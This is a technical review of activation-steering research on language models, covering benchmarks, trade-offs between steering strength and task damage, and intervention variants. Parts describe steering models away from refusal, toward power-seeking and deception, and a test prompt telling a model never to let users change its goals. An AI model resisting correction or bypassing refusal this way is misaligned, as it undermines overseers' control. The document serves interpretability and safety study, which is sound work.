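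Steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not work when the model writes its own answer. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people change it. The system message told the model never to let the user change it or its goals, and the user then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question offered two answers. When the researchers removed only the options, it said it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

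This compares only one sampled answer in each format, so chance could explain the difference. The opposing system message may not have caused the failure either, because the corrigibility vector also failed to make corrigible answers more likely in a larger test with 50 open-ended prompts, which doesn't seem to have used that message. The vector may therefore not work in open-ended text, whatever the prompt asks for.

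A second example from Pres and colleagues shows that judging steering by a single answer can understate its effect. They steered the model towards short-sightedness, while the system message told it to think about the long term. The question offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and the prompt ended with the start of an answer: "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option", which looks like a failure of steering. But "latter" had a probability of only 39%, while "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had 55%. None of those three words was among the ten most likely without steering. The vector had therefore made a short-sighted continuation more likely than not, despite the system message and the farsighted start of the answer.

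Multiple choice probably favours the vector, because researchers often build vectors from the same kind of question, the prompt presents the steered behaviour as a permitted answer, and a single letter decides the result. The letter assigned to the target answer also matters. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors worked better when it was A than when it was B, or the reverse, even though they had balanced the letters in the training examples. In open text, the model has to express the behaviour in its own words, and a long answer gives it more chances to return to the prompt's request.

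### What decides the winner

Even in open-ended text, the code vectors often overrode the prompt. This may be because the start of the answer largely determines the rest. Once a program has imported NumPy, the rest of the code will probably use it, and a reply that opens with the curly bracket of a JSON object will probably continue as JSON, much as choosing the letter A settles a multiple-choice answer. A vector towards a personality trait or a topic, by contrast, has to keep affecting the text for many sentences while the prompt's request is still in the context.

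Stronger steering helps only up to a point. In the system-user conflicts, compliance with the system message rose from 40% at strength 5 to 46% at 6 and 53% at 7, then levelled off, and the output was severely repetitive by strength 10. Rahman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered CodeGemma between Matplotlib and Seaborn with neutral prompts. Stronger steering made the model use the target library more often, but eventually the code became repetitive or incomplete. Steering can therefore fail to override a strong request because the text breaks down before the steering is strong enough.

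Steering also depends on whether the vector can produce the target behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on different kinds of behaviour, testing each method separately rather than in conflict. For personality traits, steering scored 91, slightly above the 88 for a prompted Llama model. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. A vector may make a model more cheerful without containing the facts and mannerisms needed to imitate a particular person. The same limit may apply to steering toward a rarely used library, because making the library's name more likely doesn't give the model the knowledge to use it.

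Models also differ in how much weight they give to the instruction. When the system and user messages conflicted, the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. They steered only Llama-3.1-8B, which followed it least. That model followed an instruction less often when it was in the system message than when both conflicting instructions were in the user's message. Steering it towards the system message therefore meant overcoming a strong tendency to follow the user, but the same vector strength might have a much larger or smaller effect in another model.

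The code study suggests that success with neutral prompts doesn't reliably predict which model will be easiest to steer against a request. CodeGemma responded most strongly to steering when the prompts were neutral, but Qwen2.5-Coder had the strongest, though most uneven, results when the prompts asked for the alternative library. Under the additive view, the request may have had more weight in CodeGemma than in Qwen. The request may instead have weakened the vector more in CodeGemma. The share of answers that use the target library is consistent with either explanation.

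## How steering damages the task, and how benchmarks score both

When a vector overrides the prompt, the model may do the task worse. For example, if the bridge vector turns a request for a sponge cake recipe into an essay on suspension cables, a test that checks only for the steered topic counts the output as a success, even though it contains no recipe. Several benchmarks therefore score the steered behaviour and the task together. Combined scores make rankings of methods fairer, but they can also hide why a method failed.

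### How AxBench scores an answer

*AxBench* takes ordinary instructions of the kind people give a chatbot and tests whether each method can insert a concept that usually has nothing to do with them. The 500 concepts come from the labels of SAE latents and include fishing, dog training and punctuation marks. Besides rating the concept, the judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 for how closely the answer relates to the instruction and for how fluent it is. The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

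S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C, I and F are the concept, instruction and fluency scores. If any of them is zero, S is zero. With the bridge vector and the cake question, this gives:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent essay on the bridge, no cake | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary recipe, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
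| Recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Recipe with the bridge worked in throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two answers both score zero, the first because the vector stopped the model from doing the task and the second because the vector had no visible effect. An ordinary mean would give both 1.33, so a vector that did nothing would look fairly good. The harmonic mean avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

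The instruction score is also lenient, because the judge considers only whether the answer is on the right topic, not whether it is informative. Willison's pretzel recipe, which includes bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, would probably get full marks on all three scales. AxBench can therefore detect when an answer no longer contains a recipe, but not when the recipe is one that shouldn't be followed.

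### Prompting against steering

In the original comparison, the researchers tried each steering method at 14 strengths. For each concept, they picked the strength with the best overall score on five instructions and tested it on five others. For prompting, a language model wrote a short text telling the steered model to include the concept, and the researchers put this text before the user's instruction. The table shows average scores out of 2, combining the two layers tested in each model.

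| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A method would score 0.24 if about one answer in eight were perfect and the rest scored zero. With the larger model, the score for prompting rose by half, but the score for the difference of means did not improve. A more capable model is probably better at combining two requests, and steering with a fixed vector doesn't use that ability.

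The ranking also depends on the vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders because their latents were poorly labelled. They relabelled latents in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several forums, but still fell short of prompting. The new labels probably also made the test easier, since prompting scores rose too.

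The concept scores for steering and prompting were now almost equal, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from the instruction and fluency scores. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model. They also point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat, because the model was trained to follow instructions.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) used 50 AxBench concepts and a different judge. Prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.05 in three models. The paper's own method, which filters out of the vector whatever other concepts share, scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. Without steering, the models scored about 0.16 because some concepts turn up by chance, so a low score should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero.

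*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench's overall score. One of them, A-PSR, uses trained vectors at every layer and varies their strength from token to token. Prompting still scores well above steering with a plain difference of means.

Human raters broadly support such rankings, but averages over many answers are more trustworthy than any single score. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model, and the raters ranked the five in the same order as the judge did. However, people and the judge agreed poorly on the fluency of individual answers (rank correlation 0.19), partly because people gave 77% of the answers full marks for fluency, which left little variation to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly contained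 the concept but received a concept score of 0.

### How the damage varies with the behaviour

AxBench mostly tests topics. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours of five kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored how strongly each behaviour appeared and, separately, how relevant and coherent the answer was. The scores for personality traits and public figures match those in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, so the two papers are probably versions of the same study. Steering did slightly better than prompting on harmful tendencies such as deception and power-seeking (71 against 69 out of 100), but much worse on stock characters such as pirates (67 against 89).

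Task performance was much worse with steering than with prompting. Average relevance was 44 with steering and 79 to 82 with prompting, and average coherence was 49 compared with about 88. As steering strength increased, the steered behaviour became stronger at first and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The averages seem to include strengths well past the point where steering worked best, so a carefully tuned vector would probably do less damage.

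It is less clear which behaviours steer best. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits had the highest steering scores. In the strength sweep, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. Bas and Novak don't explain the difference.

Damage to the task can also look like successful steering. Hallucination (making false or invented statements) was one of the behaviours that responded most, scoring over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. A model that loses track of the question and becomes incoherent will make more false statements anyway, so damage might account for part of this difference. Damage is much less likely to be mistaken for cheerfulness or piracy.

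### Damage outside the steered answer

A steering vector can leave an answer on topic and still harm abilities that the prompt didn't test. Yang and colleagues' SteerScope benchmark tests for this in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Alongside the concept score, it has eleven measures of side effects, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmless requests. For each measure, the researchers subtract the steered result from the unsteered result and divide by the length of the scale. They then average the eleven losses.

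At the steering strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. Its side-effect measures fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their scales, respectively. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects.

This result doesn't depend much on how the measures are weighted. The researchers tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no steering method beat prompting on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this held for 89% to 92% of the sets. But prompting didn't beat every steering method on both counts either. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but does more damage to the task, which may be acceptable if the concept matters more.

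Scoring the task and fluency separately helps show what kind of damage a vector does. The next table gives the changes in Gemma-2-2B's scores on AxBench's 0-to-2 scales, for English instructions and for the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Instruction loss: English / other | Fluency loss: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
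| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

Even prompting lowers the instruction score a little, perhaps because a short answer that must also cover the concept has less room for the task. With A-PSR, the instruction score falls much further while the text stays fluent, so the concept seems to displace the task. With the difference of means, the instruction and fluency scores fall by almost the same amount, which looks more like the text breaking down. For each point gained on the concept score in English, the instruction score drops by about 0.84 points with the difference of means and about 0.12 with prompting.

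In the other languages, the difference-of-means vector has the same effect on the concept but does more than twice as much damage to the task. A small model may be less capable at tasks in those languages, so the same steering disrupts it more easily. A vector's effect on the task can therefore vary widely even when its effect on the concept stays constant.

Yang and colleagues found that some steering vectors slightly improved general knowledge scores at low strengths. When they reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the gains came from the vectors' specific directions and not just from any small disturbance.

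### Steering within a limit on the damage

Researchers can also handle the trade-off by deciding in advance how much damage is acceptable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) does this with Contrastive Activation Addition, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj first picked the layer where steering had the most effect on multiple-choice answers about the behaviour. Raj then found the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. Finally, Raj tested the chosen layer and strength, unchanged, on new questions.

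Steering each behaviour up and down in four models gives 56 cases:

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Under the 1-point limit, steering still changed the behaviour on new questions in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 cases stayed within the limit on the other tests. The limit is very strict for these tests, most of which had about 1,500 questions, because a strength passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was within the limit. If steering turned 2.5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, the interval would reach about 1.1 points below zero, and the strength would fail even though the overall score had not changed. Raj also notes that this kind of uncertainty may explain part of the low pass rate.

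To check whether the changes in behaviour depended on the learned direction, Raj compared each vector with three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- directions built from the same examples, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random half of the time
- random directions scaled so that they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did.

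The third control is the most demanding, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. On new questions, the real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points. All three controls had average effects close to zero, partly because random directions push some answers one way and some the other, which cancels out. Still, this is good evidence that merely disturbing the model doesn't reliably produce the target behaviour.

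The controls measured only changes in the behaviour, so they can't show whether the losses on other tests also depended on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length might do as much damage or more. If so, the damage would result from steering strongly in any direction, and we could learn little from it about the steered concept.

Staying within the 3-point limit didn't protect abilities outside the three tests. At the strengths chosen for that limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though that test had only 64 questions and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially under stronger steering (rank correlation 0.82).

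### How a quality threshold changes the ranking

In their tests of personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues counted a steering strength only if the written answers averaged above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and sticking to the task. They then reported the highest score for the trait among the strengths that passed.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a vector's score. Suppose a vector gives a trait score of 60 at low strength, 80 at medium strength and 95 at high strength, and both quality scores are 92, 86 and 60 at those strengths. The vector then scores 95 with a threshold of 50, 80 with a threshold of 85, and 60 with a threshold of 90.

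For the personality tests, the researchers repeated the whole selection with several thresholds. The table shows how much steering raised the trait scores above those of the unsteered models, averaged over three models.

| Method | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 85 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their filtered vector | +37% | +34% | +29% | +17% |
| Main direction of variation among examples of the trait | +28% | +26% | +20% | +14% |
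| Linear-AcT (adjusts activations at several layers) | +26% | +25% | +24% | +25% |
| Difference of means | +24% | +22% | +18% | +18% |

The filtered vector ranks first at thresholds up to 85 but third at 90, so its advantage depends on accepting some loss of quality. Linear-AcT has a smaller effect that persists at the strictest threshold.

The averages at 90 may not cover quite the same traits as those in the other columns, though. A stricter threshold leaves fewer strengths to choose from, so it can't raise the best score for a given trait and method. Yet the average rises slightly for Linear-AcT and from 11% to 14% for another method. Some traits may have had no strength that passed and so dropped out of the average.

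### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a steered model would repeat itself or never stop writing. So Raj also had the models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, at steering strengths that had passed the 3-point limit on the multiple-choice tests. A judge model scored how strongly each behaviour appeared, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
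|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal made the models refuse slightly less. Steering in either direction increased hallucination, as one would expect if it mainly made the models less accurate. However, the differences for refusal and hallucination are small, and nobody checked this judge's scores against human ratings.

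In 12 of the 288 combinations of model and prompt, at least one version of the answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 involved Llama-3.1-8B, when Raj steered it away from refusal or towards hallucination. Raj excluded these combinations before judging, so the scores in the table leave out the most obvious breakdowns.

### What a combined score says about the cause

A combined score can show that a method rarely produces the concept and completes the task in the same fluent answer, but we need the separate scores to learn more about the cause. If the concept is strong and the text is fluent but the task is missing, the direction can clearly produce the behaviour, and the steering was too strong for that prompt. If the task is intact but the concept is missing, the steering may have been too weak, the task may have counteracted it, or the direction may have been poor.

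Averages of the separate scores aren't enough either, because they don't show whether the same answers include both the concept and the task. Suppose half of the answers are fluent essays about the bridge and half are ordinary recipes. The average scores are 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, but every answer has an overall score of 0. If every answer instead mixes a little of the bridge with a loosely related recipe, the three averages are the same, but the overall score is 1.2. In the first case, each answer follows either the vector or the task, much as McKenzie and colleagues found that first attempts were mostly either on topic or completely derailed.

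*AxBench* reports that the instruction score falls steadily as steering strength increases, for every steering method. Because the researchers pick the strength with the best overall score, they may choose one that protects the task but is too weak to produce the concept. A low concept score at that strength doesn't mean that stronger steering would have failed. Separate scores at every strength would show whether the concept appeared at higher strengths and how far the instruction score had fallen by then. They still wouldn't show whether the task had suppressed the concept, since every AxBench prompt sets a task.

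## Whether changing where and how the vector is added helps

One way to find out why steering failed is to keep the prompt and change the intervention. Suppose the bridge vector fails on the sponge cake prompt when a researcher adds it at every token with a fixed strength, but works when the researcher adds it only at the last few tokens of the prompt. The first attempt then failed because of how the vector was added, since steering toward the same concept was possible on the same task.

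If steering starts to work after a change only to the positions where the vector is added, the original direction must have been usable. If the researcher also trained a new direction, the old one may have been the problem. Neither result rules out interference from the competing task, because the new intervention may just be better at overcoming it.

### Steering while the model reads or writes

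A model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compared steering in these two phases. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help.

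Yap steered the model towards autonomy and counted the tool calls that did something other than ask. The effect size is Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. Every steered condition used the same vector, strength (2) and scenarios.

| Tokens steered | Independent tool calls per scenario | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | – |
| Generated tokens only | 0.32 | 0.02 |
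| Prompt only | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| Both | 2.10 | 1.01 |

Someone who steered only the generated tokens might have concluded that the vector was useless. Yap thinks the choice between acting and asking is set while the model processes the prompt and then persists during generation. Three quarters of this model's layers compress earlier text into a running state instead of attending to each token, so ordinary transformers may behave differently.

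The null result is less certain than it looks, because Yap tested generation-only steering for just one trait and, with 50 scenarios, could have missed an effect size of up to about 0.4. Steering both phases also worked better than steering the prompt alone, so steering the generated tokens may matter once the prompt has been steered. The experiment didn't test steering against a competing task, since acting and asking are both ways to carry out the user's request. Yap also didn't measure whether the agent completed that request.

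Results from more conventional models also favour steering the prompt. *COLD-Steer* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering every generated token didn't consistently beat steering the prompt alone and often did worse, perhaps because small errors in the vector build up. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), additive steering of OLMo 3 7B started at the last prompt token and lasted for varying lengths. On harmful requests, brief steering gave most of the control of full steering and did less damage to general knowledge. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model write "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without further steering. This is an easy case because, although a harmful request competes with refusal, safety training already favours refusing.

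### Vectors trained to steer only the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model uses stored information about these tokens as it generates the answer, so the edit can influence the whole answer. They trained each vector's strength together with its direction, which avoids a separate search for the right strength for every concept.

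On AxBench, these vectors scored slightly higher than vectors trained the same way but to act on every token. The scores were 0.76 against 0.74 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.86 against 0.82 in Gemma-2-9B, and 1.05 against 0.92 in Qwen2.5-32B.

The difference was much larger when Bao and colleagues steered the models towards unrelated concepts while the models solved school mathematics problems, a real competing task with prompts of around 1,000 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers and the AxBench overall score on the same problems, averaged over 50 concepts.

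| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Correct, every token steered | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Correct, four prompt tokens steered | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Correct, prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Overall score, every token steered | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Overall score, four prompt tokens steered | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
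| Overall score, prompting | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |

In Qwen, the prompt-only vectors did better on both measures, so the mathematics task did not make steering impossible. In the Gemma models, they preserved far more mathematical accuracy but had a lower overall score. Four edited tokens may have too little influence in a prompt this long. The every-token vectors scored higher in Gemma, even though about nine in ten answers were wrong, because AxBench's instruction score measures only whether an answer is on topic.

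Bao and colleagues found that the two kinds of vector work differently and have different best directions. The Qwen result therefore involved a change in direction as well as position, so it doesn't show that an existing vector would work if moved to the prompt. Steering more of the prompt doesn't always help. In a smaller test on Qwen, steering the whole prompt raised the best concept score from 1.33 to 1.58 but lowered the best overall score from 1.16 to 0.88.

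### How steering draws attention away from the task

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of damage. An attention head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. The score for each earlier token j is q · k_j / √d, where q is the current token's query vector, k_j is token j's key vector, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention.

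Luo and colleagues steer the query instead of the residual stream. In place of h′ = h + αv, they use

q′ = q + λr

where r is the steering vector and λ its strength. This changes the gap between the scores of tokens i and j by

λ r · (k_i − k_j) / √d

Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves each token's share of attention unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. Steering therefore moves attention towards tokens whose keys point along r, whether or not the task needs them. If a mathematics problem contains one crucial number with a score of 3 and ten unimportant tokens with scores of 0, the number gets 67% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap by 1.5, that share falls to 31%.

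In a sample of ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one mathematics problem, a model steered towards power-seeking claimed that the cost of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

Steering of this kind works by shifting attention, so a fix has to block only the harmful shifts. When the researchers removed the parts of r that lay along the main directions of variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared too, even when those directions covered only 20% of the variation.

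Their method, key-orthogonal projection (SKOP), starts by recording Δk, the difference between the key of a focus token and the key of a less important one, for many pairs. It then computes the matrix

Σ = average of ΔkΔkᵀ

whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the two groups of keys differ most. The researchers take enough of these to cover 90% of the total, make them the columns of a matrix U, and subtract the part of r that lies along them:

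r̃ = r − UUᵀr, and then q′ = q + λr̃

The new vector r̃ is perpendicular to every column of U, so it can't change a score gap that depends only on those directions. For example, if r = (3, 4) and every Δk lies along the first axis, then r̃ = (0, 4). Luo and colleagues apply this correction to the 20% of attention heads where steering would disturb the gaps most, and keep the original r in the others.

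These are some of the results in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the two behaviours from 1 to 4.

| | No steering | Ordinary query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| School mathematics | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |

The behaviour scores and accuracy figures come from different prompts, so this is evidence of less damage, not of stronger steering against a competing task. The researchers also chose the steering strength that maximised the behaviour, regardless of the damage. A more cautious choice would probably have lowered mathematics accuracy by less than 53 points, even without SKOP.

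A second experiment measured the steering effect and retrieval accuracy on the same prompts. The model had to retrieve values from a long text while a vector steered it to put its response in quotation marks. With about 1,000 tokens of context, ordinary query steering produced the quotation marks in 88.5% of responses and SKOP in 84.6%. With 16,000 tokens, ordinary query steering produced them in 36.4% and SKOP in 71.6%. Retrieval accuracy at that length was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

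At any given strength, SKOP adds a shorter vector than ordinary steering, so its better results on long prompts are hard to attribute to a larger addition. They suggest that the problem is the form of the intervention. But the evidence comes from one model and one formatting rule. The formula also doesn't carry over to additive steering of the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and later computations at once.

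### Strength that depends on the input

A fixed strength gives every prompt the same push, although some need more than others. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate the strength from the activation itself. They replace h′ = h + αv with

h′ = h + (w · h + b)v

where w is a learned vector and b a learned number. Each layer has its own w and b, which the researchers train on ten prompts paired with answers that show the behaviour. If w is zero, the strength is fixed again.

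In the earlier toy model, the bridge vector at strength 2 raised the chance of a mention to 82% on one prompt but only 18% on the other. If the strength is instead w·h + b, with w = (0, −0.5, 0) and b = 1.5, it is still 2 on the first prompt, where h = (2, −1, 0.5), but rises to 3.5 on the second, where h = (2, −4, 0.5). The chance of a mention on the second prompt is then 50%. The effects of the prompt and the vector still add up in this example, so the success of a variable strength isn't evidence against the additive view. A variable strength may help only because it sets a suitable strength for each prompt.

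Hsu and colleagues tested 11 behaviours. With difference-of-means vectors, varying the steering strength raised average success from 69% to 82% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 75% to 87% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 76% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B. The gains varied widely by behaviour. With vectors from another kind of probe, averaged over four models, success at step-by-step mathematics rose from 42% to 76%, while success at positive sentiment rose only from 86% to 87.5% and success at overly complex vocabulary fell slightly.

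These gains concern only the target behaviour. The prompts didn't mention that behaviour, but most didn't conflict with it. For example, step-by-step reasoning helps with a mathematics problem. When the researchers steered towards one of three behaviours and tested the model on all 11 tasks, varying the strength was among the less damaging methods, but a fixed strength was about as good for two of the three behaviours.

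In an example closer to a competing task, Llama-3.1-8B had to produce JSON with a copied text and two other fields. Steering made the sentiment positive in one field and negative in the other, which a single fixed strength can't do within one answer, and the model still kept the format and copied the text correctly.

Learning the steering strength can evidently produce much of the behaviour even when the direction is random. In a control experiment on Qwen, random directions succeeded 32% of the time with a fixed strength and 72% with a learned one, compared with 65% for a concept direction with a fixed strength. The learned component has thousands of parameters per layer, so it is doubtful that the gains show the original directions were fine and only the fixed strength was at fault.

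Some of the gain may also come from adjusting each layer separately, since the fixed method used one strength for all of them. Another method that varied the strength with the input but scaled every layer by the same number did about as well as fixed steering.

Two studies of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also reach different conclusions about how much varying the steering strength matters. This model often gets stuck in loops while reasoning about mathematics. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that a weight edit devised by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the activation. Training that dependence improved the results further.

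But *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) describes a different weight edit that acts like a constant addition to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the edited model's accuracy. Fixed vectors can be enough when the same addition helps on almost every input. In both studies, steering supported the task rather than competing with it.

### Steering that imitates prompting

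Prompting usually does less damage than steering, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to copy its effect on the activations. They had models answer under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, then processed the same answers without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The fixed rule, h′ = h + αv, can't reproduce this pattern, so they used

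h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The user sets the overall strength α, and the rest of the multiplier varies from token to token. If w · h + b is negative, nothing is added at that token. Heyman and Vandeputte train w, b and v either to match the activations that prompting produces or to make the prompted answer likely. The A-PSR method in the earlier side-effect tests applies this rule at every layer.

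They also trained fixed vectors with the same goals, which helps separate the effect of varying the strength from the effect of a better direction. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, using the training goal that worked better on each test. In the format test, steering had to make the model follow a formatting rule that the prompt left out. Without steering, the model followed the rule 11% of the time.

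| Method | AxBench score | Followed the format |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vector, one layer, fixed strength | 0.90 | 13% |
| Trained vector, one layer, variable strength | 0.90 | 66% |
| Trained vectors, all layers, fixed strength | 1.05 | 50% |
| Trained vectors, all layers, variable strength | 1.12 | 72% |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 86% |

In both tests, the prompt sets a competing task by asking for something unrelated to the steered concept or format. On AxBench, a difference-of-means vector at the same layer scored 0.32. Training the vector raised the score to 0.90, with the vector still added in the same way, and varying the strength gave no further improvement at one layer. For inserting topics, the main problem was therefore how researchers had estimated the vector, not the fixed addition.

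The format results are more favourable to a variable strength. A fixed strength may be badly suited to a rule about quotation marks, for instance, which matters at only a few tokens. But poor training of the fixed vectors could explain some of the difference. Heyman and Vandeputte held α at 1 for this test, and Bao and colleagues found that fixed vectors trained this way scored below 0.1 on AxBench, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 when they trained the strength as well. Mistral 7B followed the format more often with fixed vectors at all layers (69%) than with variable ones (61%).

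A third test, on personality traits, used prompts that didn't compete with the steered trait. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered at all layers, with coherence held at 80 out of 100, trait scores were 98.9 with fixed vectors and 99.2 with variable ones. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a fixed vector to the tokens where it is useful. Better trait scores don't guarantee that the model still does the task, as the side-effect tests of A-PSR showed.

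### Changing the intervention when the prompt opposes it

The main tests of variable strength and key-orthogonal projection don't include instructions that forbid the steered behaviour. Bao and colleagues tested this case by taking ordinary instructions and having another language model add requirements to suppress the concept. Prompting the model to include the concept was the least effective way to overcome these requirements. Vectors that acted on every token at full strength were the most effective, particularly those trained on pairs of answers with and without the concept.

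These vectors also reduced mathematics performance the most. Lowering their strength to 80% or 50% didn't resolve the conflict between overriding the prompt and preserving other abilities. Prompt-only vectors offered a better balance but were less able to override the prohibition than the strongest every-token vectors, possibly because the model can attend to the prohibition each time it generates a token, while a prompt-only vector isn't added again during the answer.

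## How task-free tests could separate the explanations

Most experiments so far change the vector, its strength or its position but leave the prompt's task in place. To test whether the task stops steering, a researcher has to keep the intervention fixed and remove the task. If the bridge vector works on "Write anything you like" but fails on the sponge cake prompt, the recipe request may have either weakened the vector or outweighed it. Telling these apart requires comparing more than one pair of prompts.

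### Prompts, vectors and strengths

The full design uses task-free, supporting, unrelated and opposing prompts, as in the bridge examples. The model answers each prompt without a vector, then with the target vector and with control vectors of the same length, each at several strengths. With 50 prompts of each kind, seven control vectors and seven strengths, this comes to 11,400 answers.

Supporting prompts help show what kind of task matters. "What should I see in San Francisco?" sets a task, as the cake question does, but talking about bridges helps answer it. If the vector has less effect on both questions than on a task-free prompt, any task may be enough to weaken it. If it has less effect only on the cake question, competition is probably the cause. The opposing prompt repeats the cake question and adds a ban on bridges, so the difference in the vector's effect between those two prompts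 shows the effect of the ban.

The layer and token positions have to stay the same across all prompts. "Write anything you like" is only a few tokens long, while a detailed recipe request might have fifty. If the researcher adds the vector at every token, the longer prompt gets many more copies of it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* avoids this problem by steering only from the last prompt token onwards. The choice of layer can also bias the result. The layer that works best on task-free prompts may not be best for recipes, so the researcher should choose the layer using a separate set that contains all four kinds of prompt.

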